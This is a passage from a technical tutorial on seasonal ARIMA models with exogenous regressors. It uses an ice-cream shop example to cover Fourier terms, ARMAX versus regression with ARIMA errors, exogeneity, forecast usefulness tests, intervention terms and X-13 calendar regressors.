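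Long cycles also create a computing problem. Stata's default method needs a square matrix with (q + 1)² rows, where q is the longest moving-average lag. A monthly model that reaches back 25 months needs 26² = 676 rows. A daily model with lags of 1 and 365 days reaches back 366 days, so it would need 367² rows, or about 135,000, and the matrix would have 18 billion entries. The R functions in OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression* accept cycles of up to 350 steps but usually run out of memory above about 200.

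Even with unlimited memory, a 365-day difference would be a poor choice for the ice-cream shop. It compares each Saturday with a Friday from the year before, and one rainy day last June would lower the forecast for the same date this June but not for the dates around it. With weekly data, no seasonal difference spans exactly one year, because a year contains about 52.18 weeks and the backshift operator B can only shift the series by a whole number of weeks.

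Some series also have several seasonal cycles. Hourly electricity demand, for example, varies over the day, the week and the year. Stata lets users multiply in another seasonal factor for each cycle, but according to its manual, such models can be difficult to fit. In principle, a single weekly cycle can also cover the daily one, because a week contains a whole number of days. For half-hourly data that cycle has 336 steps, and *Harmonic predictors and multiple seasonality* estimates that a seasonal ARIMA model would need at least 1,000 observations and be slow to fit.

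### Fourier terms

Fourier terms avoid these problems by describing the seasonal pattern with smooth waves. They enter the model as regressors:

sin(2πkt/s) and cos(2πkt/s), for k = 1, 2, …, K

Each sine-cosine pair has two β coefficients, which together set the height and timing of a wave that repeats k times per cycle. For daily ice-cream sales with s = 365.25, the first pair gives one smooth rise and fall a year. The second and third pairs can make the summer peak narrower or the autumn decline steeper. Three pairs need six coefficients, whereas daily dummies would need 364. The cycle length does not have to be a whole number of time steps. Ordinary ARIMA terms handle the short-run correlation in the error n(t).

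The forecaster chooses K, the number of sine and cosine pairs. Hyndman notes in *Forecasting in R* that K cannot exceed half the cycle length. A larger K allows a more detailed, less smooth seasonal pattern. With monthly data, K = 6 gives the same fit as monthly dummies. An OTexts example fits models with each K from 1 to 6 to Australian spending in cafés and restaurants from 2004 to 2016. K = 5 gives the best value of an information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of coefficients.

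A series with several seasonal cycles needs a set of Fourier terms for each cycle. OTexts' *Complex seasonality* models the number of calls to a North American bank in five-minute intervals, with 169 intervals in a working day and 845 in a five-day week. The model uses ten sine and cosine pairs for the daily cycle and five for the weekly cycle, but one weekly pair duplicates a daily one, which leaves 28 Fourier coefficients. Four ARMA coefficients model the remaining correlation. The same method was applied to half-hourly electricity demand in Victoria, with Fourier terms for the daily, weekly and yearly cycles, but it left clear patterns in the residuals. OTexts calls that model crude, even though it also includes temperature and working days.

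The main drawback is that the pattern cannot change. According to OTexts, this is a minor problem except in long series, because seasonality is usually very stable in practice. Canova and Hansen's results suggest more caution, at least for the kinds of series they tested. When the pattern does change, *Weekly, daily and sub-daily data* recommends TBATS, a method that lets the seasonal pattern change over time, but it recommends the ARIMA approach when outside variables are useful. A SARIMAX model can also combine the two treatments, for example with Fourier terms for the yearly pattern and ordinary seasonal terms with s = 7 for the weekly one. A holiday that moves between months, such as Easter, needs its own regressor because none of these terms can follow it.

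## Exogenous regressors and what their coefficients mean

The Fourier coefficients only describe the shape of a seasonal wave. The coefficient of an outside variable such as temperature may be easier to interpret, as β litres of ice cream per degree, but whether this interpretation is right depends on which of two similar models the software has fitted.

### Two models with one name

In regression with SARIMA errors, the autoregressive terms apply to the error. In ARMAX, they apply to sales. With one autoregressive term and no constant, the two models are:

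- Regression with AR(1) errors: y(t) = βx(t) + n(t), where n(t) = φ₁n(t−1) + ε(t)
- ARMAX: y(t) = βx(t) + φ₁y(t−1) + ε(t)

The effect of temperature is the difference in sales between two histories with identical shocks, one of which is a degree warmer in a single month. In the first model, temperature does not enter the error n(t), so n(t) is the same in both histories. Sales differ by β in the warm month and are equal afterwards. In ARMAX, the extra β litres become part of y(t), and next month's equation multiplies y(t) by φ₁. Sales are therefore φ₁β higher after one month and φ₁²β higher after two.

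If the extra degree is permanent, the effect in the first model is β in every month. In ARMAX, each month adds a new β to what remains of the earlier ones, and the total approaches

β + φ₁β + φ₁²β + … = β/(1 − φ₁)

The table uses β = 10 litres per degree and φ₁ = 0.5.

| Extra litres, by months after the rise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warm month, AR(1) errors | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
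| One warm month, ARMAX | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Permanent rise, AR(1) errors | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Permanent rise, ARMAX | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 20 |

With more autoregressive terms, the long-run effect in ARMAX is β/(1 − φ₁ − φ₂ − …). Hamaker and Mulder (2026) point out in *Autoregressive moving-average model with exogenous inputs* that moving-average terms do not change this effect. One of their examples has φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = −0.5. With those values and β = 10, a warm April would raise sales by 10 litres in both April and May, but lower them by 2.5 litres in both August and September.

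Differencing makes the two models even less alike. *Data-driven Insights for Informed Decision-Making* (2025), a study of electricity forecasting in Libya, defines its "ARIMAX" model by an equation that differences demand but not the outside variables. With one difference and no other terms, that equation is

(1 − B)y(t) = βx(t) + ε(t)

Here x determines the change in demand, so a single holiday would shift demand permanently. In regression with ARIMA errors, the effect of a holiday ends with the holiday.

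### When each form fits

In the Research tips post, Hyndman prefers regression with ARMA errors because β keeps its usual meaning, the effect on y of a one-unit rise in x. In ARMAX, β has that meaning only for given past values of y, which he considers unintuitive. He thinks the two models forecast about equally well. The course notes *Dynamic regression and “ARIMAX” models* call the ARMAX coefficient nearly uninterpretable.

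In ARMAX, β is the regressor's immediate effect and β/(1 − φ₁) is its long-run effect. Both can be useful, but the risk is that people report only the immediate effect. De Boef and Keele (2008), in *Taking Time Seriously*, reviewed time-series articles in three leading political science journals. Of 65 articles that did not use error-correction models, which estimate long-run adjustment directly, only 26% interpreted any effects over time.

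ARMAX is better when the effect of x carries over to later periods. Win Vector's *ARMAX Offerings Remain a Muddle* gives the example of a car park. Concert-goers park for one evening and leave, which suits regression with autoregressive errors. A marketing campaign may attract drivers who keep coming back, which suits ARMAX. For the ice-cream shop, temperature is like the concerts and a loyalty card is like the campaign.

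But ARMAX assumes that the effect of x fades at the same rate as the effect of a shock. If the shop loses 20% of its festival customers each month but only 5% of its loyalty-card customers, a single φ₁ cannot describe both rates. Some effects do not fade geometrically. Hamaker and Mulder describe a researcher who expects the benefits of anger-management training to decline slowly at first and faster later, a pattern that ARMAX cannot produce.

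### One equation for both

Multiplying the regression with AR(1) errors by 1 − φ₁B gives

y(t) = φ₁y(t−1) + βx(t) − φ₁βx(t−1) + ε(t)

This equation also has last month's sales on the right-hand side, but the term −φ₁βx(t−1) removes the part that came from last month's temperature. ARMAX leaves that term out. Both models are therefore special cases of

y(t) = φ₁y(t−1) + β₁x(t) + β₂x(t−1) + ε(t)

in which a permanent rise in x has a long-run effect of (β₁ + β₂)/(1 − φ₁). Regression with AR(1) errors requires β₂ = −φ₁β₁, which reduces the long-run effect to β₁. ARMAX requires β₂ = 0.

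A forecaster can estimate β₂ freely and test which restriction fits, as *Lagged Outcomes, Lagged Predictors, and Lagged Errors* (Cook and Webb, 2021) recommends. De Boef and Keele found 73 articles on stationary data, of which only 10 started with a general model or tested their restrictions. Such tests are also weak when the series is short. Cook and Webb simulated a related test on series in which x had an immediate coefficient of 5 and a lagged coefficient of 0.5. The test detected the lagged effect in 35% of runs with 50 observations and in nearly all runs with 1,000.

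In *On Robust Inference in Time Series Regression*, Baillie, Diebold and colleagues (2022) recommend including lags of both y and x as a general practice. According to *Modern strategies for time series regression* (2020), the unrestricted equation with these lags should forecast about as well as regression with AR(1) errors, with slightly more uncertainty because it has an extra coefficient to estimate.

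### Transfer functions

Box and Jenkins popularised a broader class, transfer-function models, which contains both forms:

y(t) = [β(B)/v(B)]x(t) + [θ(B)/φ(B)]ε(t)

Dividing by 1 − φ₁B is the same as multiplying by 1 + φ₁B + φ₁²B² + …, so a denominator produces an effect that fades gradually. The numerator β(B) can give x a separate effect at each of several lags. Regression with ARMA errors has β(B) = β and v(B) = 1. ARMAX also has β(B) = β, but its v(B) must equal φ(B), so the effects of x and the shocks fade at the same rate. A transfer function allows different rates, so for the shop, v(B) = 1 − 0.95B could describe the loyalty card and φ(B) = 1 − 0.8B the festival customers.

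This flexibility requires choosing more orders, and Hyndman calls Box and Jenkins's method for choosing them cumbersome and difficult. An easier option is to keep the SARIMAX form and add last month's x as another regressor with its own β. Simple correlations are a poor guide to which lags to include. In data that Hamaker and Mulder simulated, sunshine directly affected happiness only on the same day, but today's happiness was more strongly correlated with yesterday's sunshine than with today's. Both series were highly autocorrelated, and part of yesterday's happiness carried over into today's.

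### What happens when software fits the wrong form

*SARIMAX and ARIMA*, in the statsmodels documentation, uses a simulation to show how much the choice of form can matter. It generates 5,000 observations from a regression with AR(1) errors, a constant of 10, β = 3, φ₁ = 0.8 and a white-noise regressor. It then fits the data with SARIMAX and with AutoReg, a function that fits the ARMAX form without moving-average terms.

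| | True value | SARIMAX | AutoReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 3 | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| φ₁ | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Standard error of β | | 0.011 | 0.021 |

AutoReg estimates β correctly because x(t) is drawn independently at each step and is therefore uncorrelated with y(t−1), so a wrong coefficient on y(t−1) cannot distort the estimate of β.

The estimate of φ₁ is wrong because AutoReg applies it to all of y(t−1), including 3x(t−1), which has no effect on y(t). Only the error n(t−1) carries over to y(t). The shocks have a variance of 1, so the error has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.78, while 3x has a variance of 9. The error accounts for 24% of the variance of y, so the expected coefficient is 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.19, close to the estimate of 0.18. Someone reading the AutoReg output would conclude that shocks fade almost immediately, and that a permanent rise in x has a long-run effect of 3.03/(1 −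 0.18) = 3.7 instead of 3.

AutoReg also forecasts worse: even if x is known, its one-step errors have a standard deviation of about 1.54, compared with 1 for the correct model. Hyndman's view that the two forms forecast about equally well therefore does not hold for these data, although adding x(t−1) to AutoReg would remove the difference.

With a more realistic regressor, the estimate of β would be wrong too. Temperature is autocorrelated, so this month's value is related to last month's sales. If x had the same variance but an autocorrelation of 0.8 at lag 1, 0.64 at lag 2 and so on, fitting the ARMAX form to a very long record would give β = 2.11 and φ₁ = 0.37. These errors come from the mismatch between model and data. When the data in the documentation are generated from the ARMAX equation instead, AutoReg recovers 3.03 and 0.80.

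Function names do not reliably indicate which model a package fits, as this list from the software manuals, Research tips and Win Vector shows.

| Function | Model fitted with outside variables |
|---|---|
| SARIMAX and ARIMA in statsmodels | Regression with SARIMA errors |
| AutoReg in statsmodels | ARMAX without moving-average terms |
| arima and auto.arima in R | Regression with ARIMA errors |
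| arimax in R's TSA package | Transfer function |
| regARIMA in MATLAB | Regression with ARIMA errors |
| arima in MATLAB | ARMAX |

### Two conventions for the intercept

On the simulated data, the SARIMAX and ARIMA classes in statsmodels give identical estimates of β and φ₁, but SARIMAX reports an intercept of 1.98 and ARIMA reports 9.77. The ARIMA class treats the constant as a regressor:

y(t) = c + βx(t) + n(t)

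The SARIMAX class puts it in the equation for the error, as its statsmodels reference page shows:

(1 − φ₁B)n(t) = c + ε(t)

Dividing the second constant by 1 − φ₁ gives the first, since 1.98/(1 − 0.797) is about 9.8. MathWorks' *Alternative ARIMA Model Representations* uses the same rule in reverse to convert a regression to the ARMAX form. With autoregressive coefficients of 0.8 and −0.4, an intercept of 0.2 becomes 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 + 0.4) = 0.12.

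The same problem is more serious for time trends. In another statsmodels example, a series grows by 0.5 per step, and the estimated trend coefficient is 0.50 in the ARIMA class but 0.10 in SARIMAX. A reader who took 0.10 as the growth rate would understate it by a factor of five. Users can avoid this by passing the constant and the time index to SARIMAX as regressors, so that their coefficients are the level and the growth rate.

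### Differencing both sides

Differencing the error means differencing both sales and temperature, so a constant in the regression drops out. The notes *Dynamic regression models* explain that users of R's fable package have to add a constant if they want the model to include drift.

β keeps its meaning, but the differenced data contain less information about it. Take the regressor for the rival shop, which is 0 before the opening and 1 afterwards. Its difference is 1 in the opening month and 0 in every other month. If the error is a random walk whose shocks have a standard deviation of 20 litres, the estimate of β is simply the change in sales that month, with a standard error of 20 litres. If the error is white noise and the model takes no difference, the estimate compares the average of 60 months before the opening with the average of 12 months after it. Its standard error is about 6 litres.

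The textbook section *Estimation* notes that forecasters commonly difference all the variables if any of them needs differencing, so that the relationship between y and x keeps its form. Differencing only y would make β the effect of x on the change in y, as in the equation from the Libyan study.

The exception is when the two series are cointegrated, meaning that each has a unit root but some combination of them, y(t) − βx(t), is stationary. Suppose the price of cream, x, and the shop's price for a tub, y, both behave like random walks, but the owner adjusts the price of a tub whenever it is too high or too low relative to the price of cream. The difference between y and βx then keeps returning to its usual level. Here a regression on the original prices estimates β consistently, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the series get longer, and the error needs no differencing.

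Differencing would discard useful information. With an AR(1) error, the model for the original prices can be written as

(1 − B)y(t) = β(1 − B)x(t) − (1 − φ₁)n(t−1) + ε(t)

The middle term moves the price of a tub back toward the level given by the regression. If the price is 40 cents too high and φ₁ is 0.5, the model predicts that half of that gap will close next month. Economists call this adjustment error correction. A regression in differences without further terms omits the middle term, so it predicts that the whole gap will remain. De Boef and Keele stress that error correction also occurs in stationary series, so it is not in itself evidence of cointegration.

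The forecaster therefore has to check whether the regression's residuals have a unit root. The test needs stricter critical values than usual, because estimating β already minimizes the residuals' variance. If the residuals have a unit root, the apparent relationship may be spurious.

### Two meanings of "exogenous"

In software, "exogenous" means only that the user supplies x and the model does not forecast it. Statisticians use the word more strictly. Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979), in *Exogeneity*, call a variable exogenous for a given purpose in estimation or prediction if an analyst can take its values as given without losing relevant information from the sample.

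The causal meaning is different. Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, expresses it as

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x)

The left side of Pearl's equation is the distribution of y when someone sets x to a value, and the right side is the distribution of y when x happens to have that value. Suppose a neighbouring shop's sunglasses sales predict demand for ice cream because both rise in sunny weather. A model with sunglasses sales as the regressor may forecast well and have a large β. But the two sides of the equation differ, because giving away sunglasses would do little to increase demand for ice cream.

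Pearl argues that a joint probability distribution alone cannot show what causes what, however well it is known. A SARIMAX model can therefore have white-noise residuals and forecast accurately even when its β has no causal meaning.

### Is β the effect of x?

This question matters most for variables the owner can control. Suppose each extra euro of advertising raises ice cream sales by 0.5 litres in the same month. Omitted variables, feedback and correlated regressors can all make the estimated coefficient differ from 0.5.

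If the owner advertises more in warm months and the model omits temperature, β will include part of the weather's effect. Suppose months with €100 more advertising are on average 3 degrees warmer, and each degree adds 10 litres. An ordinary regression would estimate the effect of the €100 as 80 litres instead of 50. SARIMA errors can describe the autocorrelation that temperature leaves in n(t), but they do not remove this bias, because unexpected warmth is still part of the shock and still coincides with advertising.

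The same problem arises in the common practice of measuring an intervention's effect with a regressor that switches from 0 to 1. *Estimating the causal effect of an intervention in a time series setting* (2021) warns that the regressor's coefficient may reflect an undetected confounder or people's anticipation of the intervention. In Hamaker and Mulder's *Dynamic regression*, a man wants to know whether cycling improves his mood, but the weather and his energy level may affect both. The article suggests including those variables or deciding at random when to cycle. The shop owner could also toss a coin to choose the advertising months.

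Feedback means that sales also influence x. Suppose the owner raises advertising by €2 for every litre of last month's negative shock, and cuts it by €2 for every litre of a positive one. A negative shock also lowers sales in the next month, when the extra advertising runs. Let φ₁ be 0.8, let the shocks have a standard deviation of 20 litres, and let unrelated changes in the budget have a standard deviation of €40. In a long record, an ordinary regression of sales on advertising would give 0.3 litres per euro instead of 0.5.

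SARIMAX can avoid this bias. Once the model accounts for the carry-over, only the new shock ε(t) is left unexplained, and the owner did not know it when setting the budget. Perron and González-Coya (2022), in *Feasible GLS for Time Series Regression*, show that modelling the error's autocorrelation gives a consistent β if x is predetermined, meaning that it may respond to past shocks but is uncorrelated with current and future ones. The software has to estimate β and φ₁ together, as SARIMAX does by default in statsmodels. Taking φ₁ from the residuals of an ordinary regression would carry over that regression's bias.

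Many econometricians have taught the opposite. *A New Test for Market Efficiency and Uncovered Interest Parity* (2022) repeats Hansen and Hodrick's 1980 argument that methods of this kind require strict exogeneity, meaning that x is unrelated to past, present and future errors. According to *Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity* (2023), that condition is seldom plausible in economic time series. The disagreement is partly about which error x must be unrelated to. In the older argument it is n(t), which contains old shocks as well as the new one, whereas for Perron and González-Coya it is ε(t) alone. They accept that ordinary regression is valid in the setting Hansen and Hodrick studied, forecasts several steps ahead, but argue that modelling the errors also works there if the moving-average part is invertible.

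Neither method helps if the owner reacts within the same month, for example by advertising in the last week of a slow June, because advertising is then correlated with June's shock. Even if the owner reacts more slowly, β measures only the effect of advertising on sales, not how sales later change the advertising budget. Whenever y affects x, Hamaker and Mulder recommend a multivariate model, which describes both variables together.

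Correlated regressors mainly make coefficient estimates less precise. If the model includes both advertising and temperature, β for advertising is the effect of an extra euro at a given temperature, but the data contain few months in which advertising changed and temperature did not, or the reverse. If the two regressors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation. The forecasts may still be good as long as the owner keeps advertising in warm months. If that habit changes, errors in the two coefficients no longer offset each other.

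With a seasonal difference, the model also estimates β for temperature by comparing each month with the same month a year earlier, such as this July with last July. This removes the influence of anything that recurs identically every year, such as school holidays. But if Julys differ by only two or three degrees, the estimate rests on small differences in temperature. Using it to predict sales in a July ten degrees warmer than usual assumes that the relationship is still linear at that temperature.

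## When an outside variable improves a forecast

To forecast July's ice-cream sales in April, the owner needs a forecast of July's temperature as well as a value for β. If the temperature forecast is inaccurate enough, leaving temperature out of the model gives a better sales forecast, even when β is exactly right.

### Where future values come from

| Source of the future value | Example for the shop | What can go wrong |
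|---|---|---|
| The calendar or the owner's own plans | Public holidays, the price of a tub | The plans change |
| Someone else's forecast | Tomorrow's temperature | The forecast is wrong |
| Nobody, so the owner has to predict it | A rival's prices next summer | They may be as hard to predict as sales |
| An assumption | "Suppose July is 3 degrees warmer than usual" | July turns out differently |

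According to *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021), variables whose values people can fix in advance, such as promotions, holidays and the dates of special events, generally improve forecasts. Other variables are less dependable. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) cites a study of retail sales in which data on competing products' promotions added little.

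A forecaster can avoid predicting x by using only values that are already known. For a July forecast made in April, that means temperatures from April or earlier. Athanasopoulos, Song and Sun (2017), in *Bagging in Tourism Demand Modeling and Forecasting*, built such models for tourist arrivals in Australia from six countries, using past values of economic variables such as prices and exchange rates. The approach suits variables that act with a delay, as exchange rates may when people book holidays months ahead. It would barely improve the shop's forecast, because April's weather has almost no effect on how much ice cream people eat in July.

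A scenario forecast is conditional on the scenario, so its prediction interval covers the uncertainty about sales if July is 3 degrees warmer, but not the uncertainty about whether July will be that warm. If the scenario concerns something the owner would change, such as the price, the coefficient β also has to measure its causal effect on sales.

### How accurate a forecast of x has to be

Suppose the forecaster knows β exactly. Let e be the error in the forecast of x, and let u be the error in the forecast of n, the part of sales that temperature does not explain. The error in the sales forecast is then βe + u. If e and u are unrelated, its mean squared error is

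β² × (mean squared error of x's forecast) + (mean square of u)

A forecaster who leaves temperature out is in effect using its mean every time. The error is then β(x − mean of x) + u. If x is also unrelated to u, the mean squared error is

β² × (variance of x) + (mean square of u)

Including x improves the forecast only when the mean squared error of the forecast of x is smaller than the variance of x. The coefficient β affects the size of the gain or loss, but not its sign.

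For the shop, let β be 10 litres per degree, let July temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and let u have a standard deviation of 20 litres. Without temperature, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in the July forecast is 28 litres. The table compares temperature forecasts of different quality. Its last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| Typical error in temperature | Typical error in sales | Share of outcomes inside the printed 95% interval |
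|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 20 litres | 95% |
| 1 degree | 22 litres | 92% |
| 2 degrees | 28 litres | 83% |
| 3 degrees | 36 litres | 72% |

The intervals fail because standard software treats the future values of x as certain. It prints ±39 litres in every row.

The variance in this condition is the variance in x that a model without x doesn't already account for. Temperatures vary by far more than 2 degrees over a year, but seasonal terms already account for July being warm, so only the variation around the July mean counts. If warm Junes tend to precede warm Julys, June's sales also contain some information about July's temperature, and an outside forecast has to be more accurate than a prediction that uses it. In a model that uses ordinary differencing, leaving x out amounts to assuming that x will keep its latest value or its average growth, so the outside forecast has to be compared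 with that assumption instead.

Ashley proposed essentially the same comparison for macroeconomic variables in 1983. Ashley's index divides the mean squared error of a variable's forecast by the variable's variance. If the index is above 1, using that forecast as an input makes the final forecast less accurate than leaving the variable out. According to Makridakis and colleagues, Ashley argued in 1988 that the forecasts of many macroeconomic variables were too inaccurate to use. An index calculated from a few dozen forecasts can fall on the wrong side of 1 by chance, and *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) developed two significance tests and a Bayesian method to assess whether this has happened.

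A temperature forecast with an index above 1 can still contain information. Suppose the forecast equals the true temperature plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, which gives an index of 9/4. If the owner shrinks each forecast toward the July mean, keeping 4/(4 + 9) or 31% of the predicted deviation, the typical error in temperature falls to 1.7 degrees and the typical error in sales falls to 26 litres, slightly better than leaving temperature out. Fitting β to past temperature forecasts instead of past measurements does this shrinking automatically.

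In practice, the software also has to estimate β. Even if the future x is known exactly, including it improves the forecast only when the true β is larger in absolute value than the standard error of its estimate. Otherwise, the error in estimating β adds more to the forecast error than including x removes.

### Tests with and without hindsight

An ex-post test of a model with outside variables gives it the true future values of those variables, while an ex-ante test gives it only what a forecaster could have known at the time. *The future of forecasting competitions* recommends ex-ante tests for competitions. Entrants forecasting wind power, for example, may use short-term weather forecasts but not the wind later measured at a nearby weather station. The 2012 Global Energy Forecasting Competition instead supplied actual temperatures for the forecast period, so its results show how much temperature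 improves a forecast when its future values are known exactly.

Makridakis and colleagues suggest comparing forecasts of y from a model that uses an outside variable x with forecasts from a model that uses none, both ex post (using actual values of x) and ex ante (using forecasts of x). If the model with x is less accurate even ex post, the relationship between x and y is too weak or too poorly estimated to help, or it has changed. If the model is more accurate ex post but less accurate ex ante, the forecasts of x are the problem.

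### The tourism competition

*The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) assembled 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series from tourism bodies and earlier academic studies. It compared pure time-series methods, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, with models that used explanatory variables. The models with explanatory variables included dynamic regression, which is another name for regression with ARIMA errors, and models whose coefficients could change over time. The explanatory variables included prices in the destination relative to those in the tourists' home country.

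The pure time-series methods were more accurate. On the yearly data, even a naive forecast was hard to beat.

More surprisingly, the models with explanatory variables forecast better ex ante than ex post, so using the true future prices made their forecasts worse. This can happen if β has changed, but it cannot happen on average if β is right and x is unrelated to the other errors. Suppose the shop's model still uses 10 litres per degree after the true figure has fallen to 2, and July is 4 degrees warmer than usual. The correct adjustment is then 8 litres. The model adds 40 if it is given the true temperature, but only 10 if it is given a cautious forecast of 1 degree above normal.

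Makridakis and colleagues draw the same conclusion about tourism, and note that models with changing coefficients did better than models with fixed ones. The models with changing coefficients still forecast less accurately than the pure time-series methods. Makridakis and colleagues attribute this to poor forecasts of the explanatory variables, but models with changing coefficients also have more to estimate, which could account for some of the gap. The relationship was also unstable in the later Australian study, where economic variables predicted arrivals reliably until Lehman Brothers collapsed in the third quarter of 2008, but not afterwards.

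*The future of forecasting competitions* reports that explanatory variables helped with forecasts one step ahead, an exception that the competition's own summary does not mention. The two accounts could both be true if the gain at one step was too small to outweigh the losses at longer horizons. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the organisers could not release the explanatory variables, as Peter Ellis explains in *Tourism competition data* (2016).

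Several smaller studies had found that models with economic variables forecast tourism better than pure time-series methods. The competition covered far more series, so it is stronger evidence about what to expect for a typical series. It is less informative about a destination where one variable has an unusually strong and steady effect.

### Temperature and electricity demand

The standard example of a helpful outside variable is temperature, which improves forecasts of electricity demand. Weather services forecast temperature well a few days ahead, and its relationship with demand is strong and lasting because people keep heating their homes when it is cold and cooling them when it is hot. Demand is lowest at around 20°C, so a single β for temperature would be wrong. A common solution uses two regressors, such as the number of degrees below 18°C and the number above 22°C, each with its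 own β.

In the Chicago data from *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026), each degree Fahrenheit by which the day's high exceeds 75°F (24°C) adds roughly 340 to 480 megawatts to the evening peak. Betting markets reduced the error of the best public temperature forecast by about a third of a degree, or 10%, which implies that the public forecast is typically wrong by around 3°F. If summer highs vary by 8°F around their seasonal average, ignoring temperature on hot days would typically add an error of 2,700 to 3,800 megawatts to a demand forecast. Using the public temperature forecast would reduce that error to about 1,000 to 1,400 megawatts. The temperature forecast's mean squared error is about 14% of the variance of the daily highs, so it easily passes Ashley's test.

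Competition results agree with this calculation. Entrants in the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions of 2014 and 2017 did not have the future temperatures, yet models built on temperature dominated the rankings. *The future of forecasting competitions* reports that temperature forecasts helped in such competitions at short horizons but had mixed results further ahead. The condition above implies this pattern, because a weather forecast's error grows with the horizon until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average.

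Forecasts from different weather services also differ. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) uses temperature and cloud forecasts from several services to forecast national demand in France, because actual weather would not be available in time. The differences between pairs of temperature forecasts had standard deviations of 0.57 to 0.74°C.

Temperature explains less of the electricity demand of single households. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) gave some of its models the recorded temperature, so their test was ex post. Every model still missed the abrupt start of the heating season. Each household decides when to switch on a heater, and those decisions vary from day to day. Many of these differences probably cancel out across a whole country, so β describes a steadier relationship there.

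### Intervention terms

Forecasters can also construct a regressor to describe a single event, such as a festival or a new law. Statisticians call this an intervention term. Three shapes are common:

| Month relative to the event | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Meaning of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A change in one month only |
| Step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A lasting change in level |
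| Ramp | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | A change that grows by β every month |

The future values of these regressors are known once the forecaster has chosen a shape, so they mainly help by keeping a past event from distorting later forecasts. Suppose a street festival added 50 litres to sales last July and will not return. A model that forecasts each July from the previous one would forecast 50 litres too much for next July, but a pulse assigns the extra sales to the festival. If the festival returns, the owner can set the pulse to 1 again. The festival's effect would then be estimated from a single month, with a standard error of about 20 litres if the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 litres.

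Researchers use the same terms to evaluate policies. In January 2014, the Australian government ended refills on prescriptions for the 25 mg tablet of quetiapine, an antipsychotic, to discourage doctors from prescribing it for unapproved uses. A 2021 guide, *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, fits a seasonal ARIMA model with a step and a ramp to the number of times pharmacies dispensed the tablet each month.

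The estimated step was −3,285 dispensings, with a 95% confidence interval from −4,465 to −2,104. The ramp was −1,397 a month, with an interval from −1,606 to −1,188. Because the ramp starts at 1, the estimated effect in January 2014 was 3,285 + 1,397 = 4,682 fewer dispensings. The reduction was 6,079 in February and grew by another 1,397 each month after that. The ramp describes only the months in the data, since a continued fall at that rate would eventually take dispensings below zero.

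These figures measure the policy's effect only if the earlier pattern would have continued without the policy. *The impact of policy interventions to promote the uptake of biosimilar medicines*, a Belgian study of cheaper alternatives to biological drugs, makes the same assumption about the trend before each policy. The assumption would fail in the Australian case if, for example, new medical advice had appeared in the same month as the policy. A comparison series that the advice would have affected but the policy did not can help detect this problem.

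The researcher also has to decide when the effect begins. The Belgian study allowed a nine-month delay for hospital drugs, because hospitals buy them through tenders that take about that long. Choosing the date or shape after looking at the results makes it easier to find an effect that is not there.

### Calendar regressors in official statistics

Statistical offices use regression with SARIMA errors to remove calendar effects before they publish seasonally adjusted figures. X-13ARIMA-SEATS, a widely used program for this, fits the regression, removes the estimated calendar effects and then estimates the seasonal pattern in what remains (U.S. Census Bureau, *X-13ARIMA-SEATS Reference Manual*, 2017). Future calendars are known, so the same regressors can also be used in forecasts.

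Easter can fall anywhere from March 22 to April 25. Findley, Wills and Monsell, of the Census Bureau, note that many retail series rise just before it. Suppose the ice-cream shop sells an extra 60 litres in the ten days ending on Easter Sunday. All ten days were in March in 2016 and in April in 2017. A model that relied on the same month of the previous year would have forecast 60 litres too much for March 2017 and 60 too little for April.

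The Easter regressor is the share of those days that falls in each month. The table follows the method in *Easter holiday*, part of the documentation for JD+, another seasonal adjustment program.

| Easter Sunday | March share | April share | March, corrected | April, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2016 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 April 2018 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 April 2015 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
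| 16 April 2017 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The corrected columns subtract 0.5, a rough long-run average for each month. Without a correction, the Easter effect would include the extra sales that March and April get in an average year, which belong to the seasonal pattern. X-13 calculates the averages more precisely. One version in SAS's *X13 Procedure* uses the dates of Easter over 500 years, starting in 1600. X-13 also ends the period on the day before Easter, and users can change the period's length. In a model with a seasonal difference, the correction doesn't affect the forecasts because the differencing removes it.

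X-13 has similar regressors for the days of the week. July 2023 had five Saturdays and five Sundays, while July 2024 had four of each and an extra Tuesday and Wednesday. If the shop sells 30 litres on a weekend day and 15 on a weekday, the calendar alone would make sales 30 litres higher in July 2023 than in July 2024. X-13 accounts for such differences with six regressors, one for each day from Monday to Saturday. Each is the number of times that day occurs in the month minus the number of Sundays. X-13 can also use an information criterion to determine whether to include calendar regressors.

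## Estimating the model, choosing its orders and checking it

In the examples so far, the coefficients and orders were mostly given. Estimating the coefficients and choosing the orders can both go wrong, and the printed prediction intervals usually don't account for the resulting uncertainty.

### Maximum likelihood

Most software looks for the coefficients that make the observed data most probable under the model. The probability density of a whole record is the density of the first observation, times the density of the second given the first, and so on. With normally distributed shocks, each of these densities is a bell curve centred on the one-step forecast. If e(t) is the one-step forecast error and v(t) is its variance under the model, the log-likelihood is

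log L = −½ × sum over t of [log 2π + log v(t) + e(t)²/v(t)]

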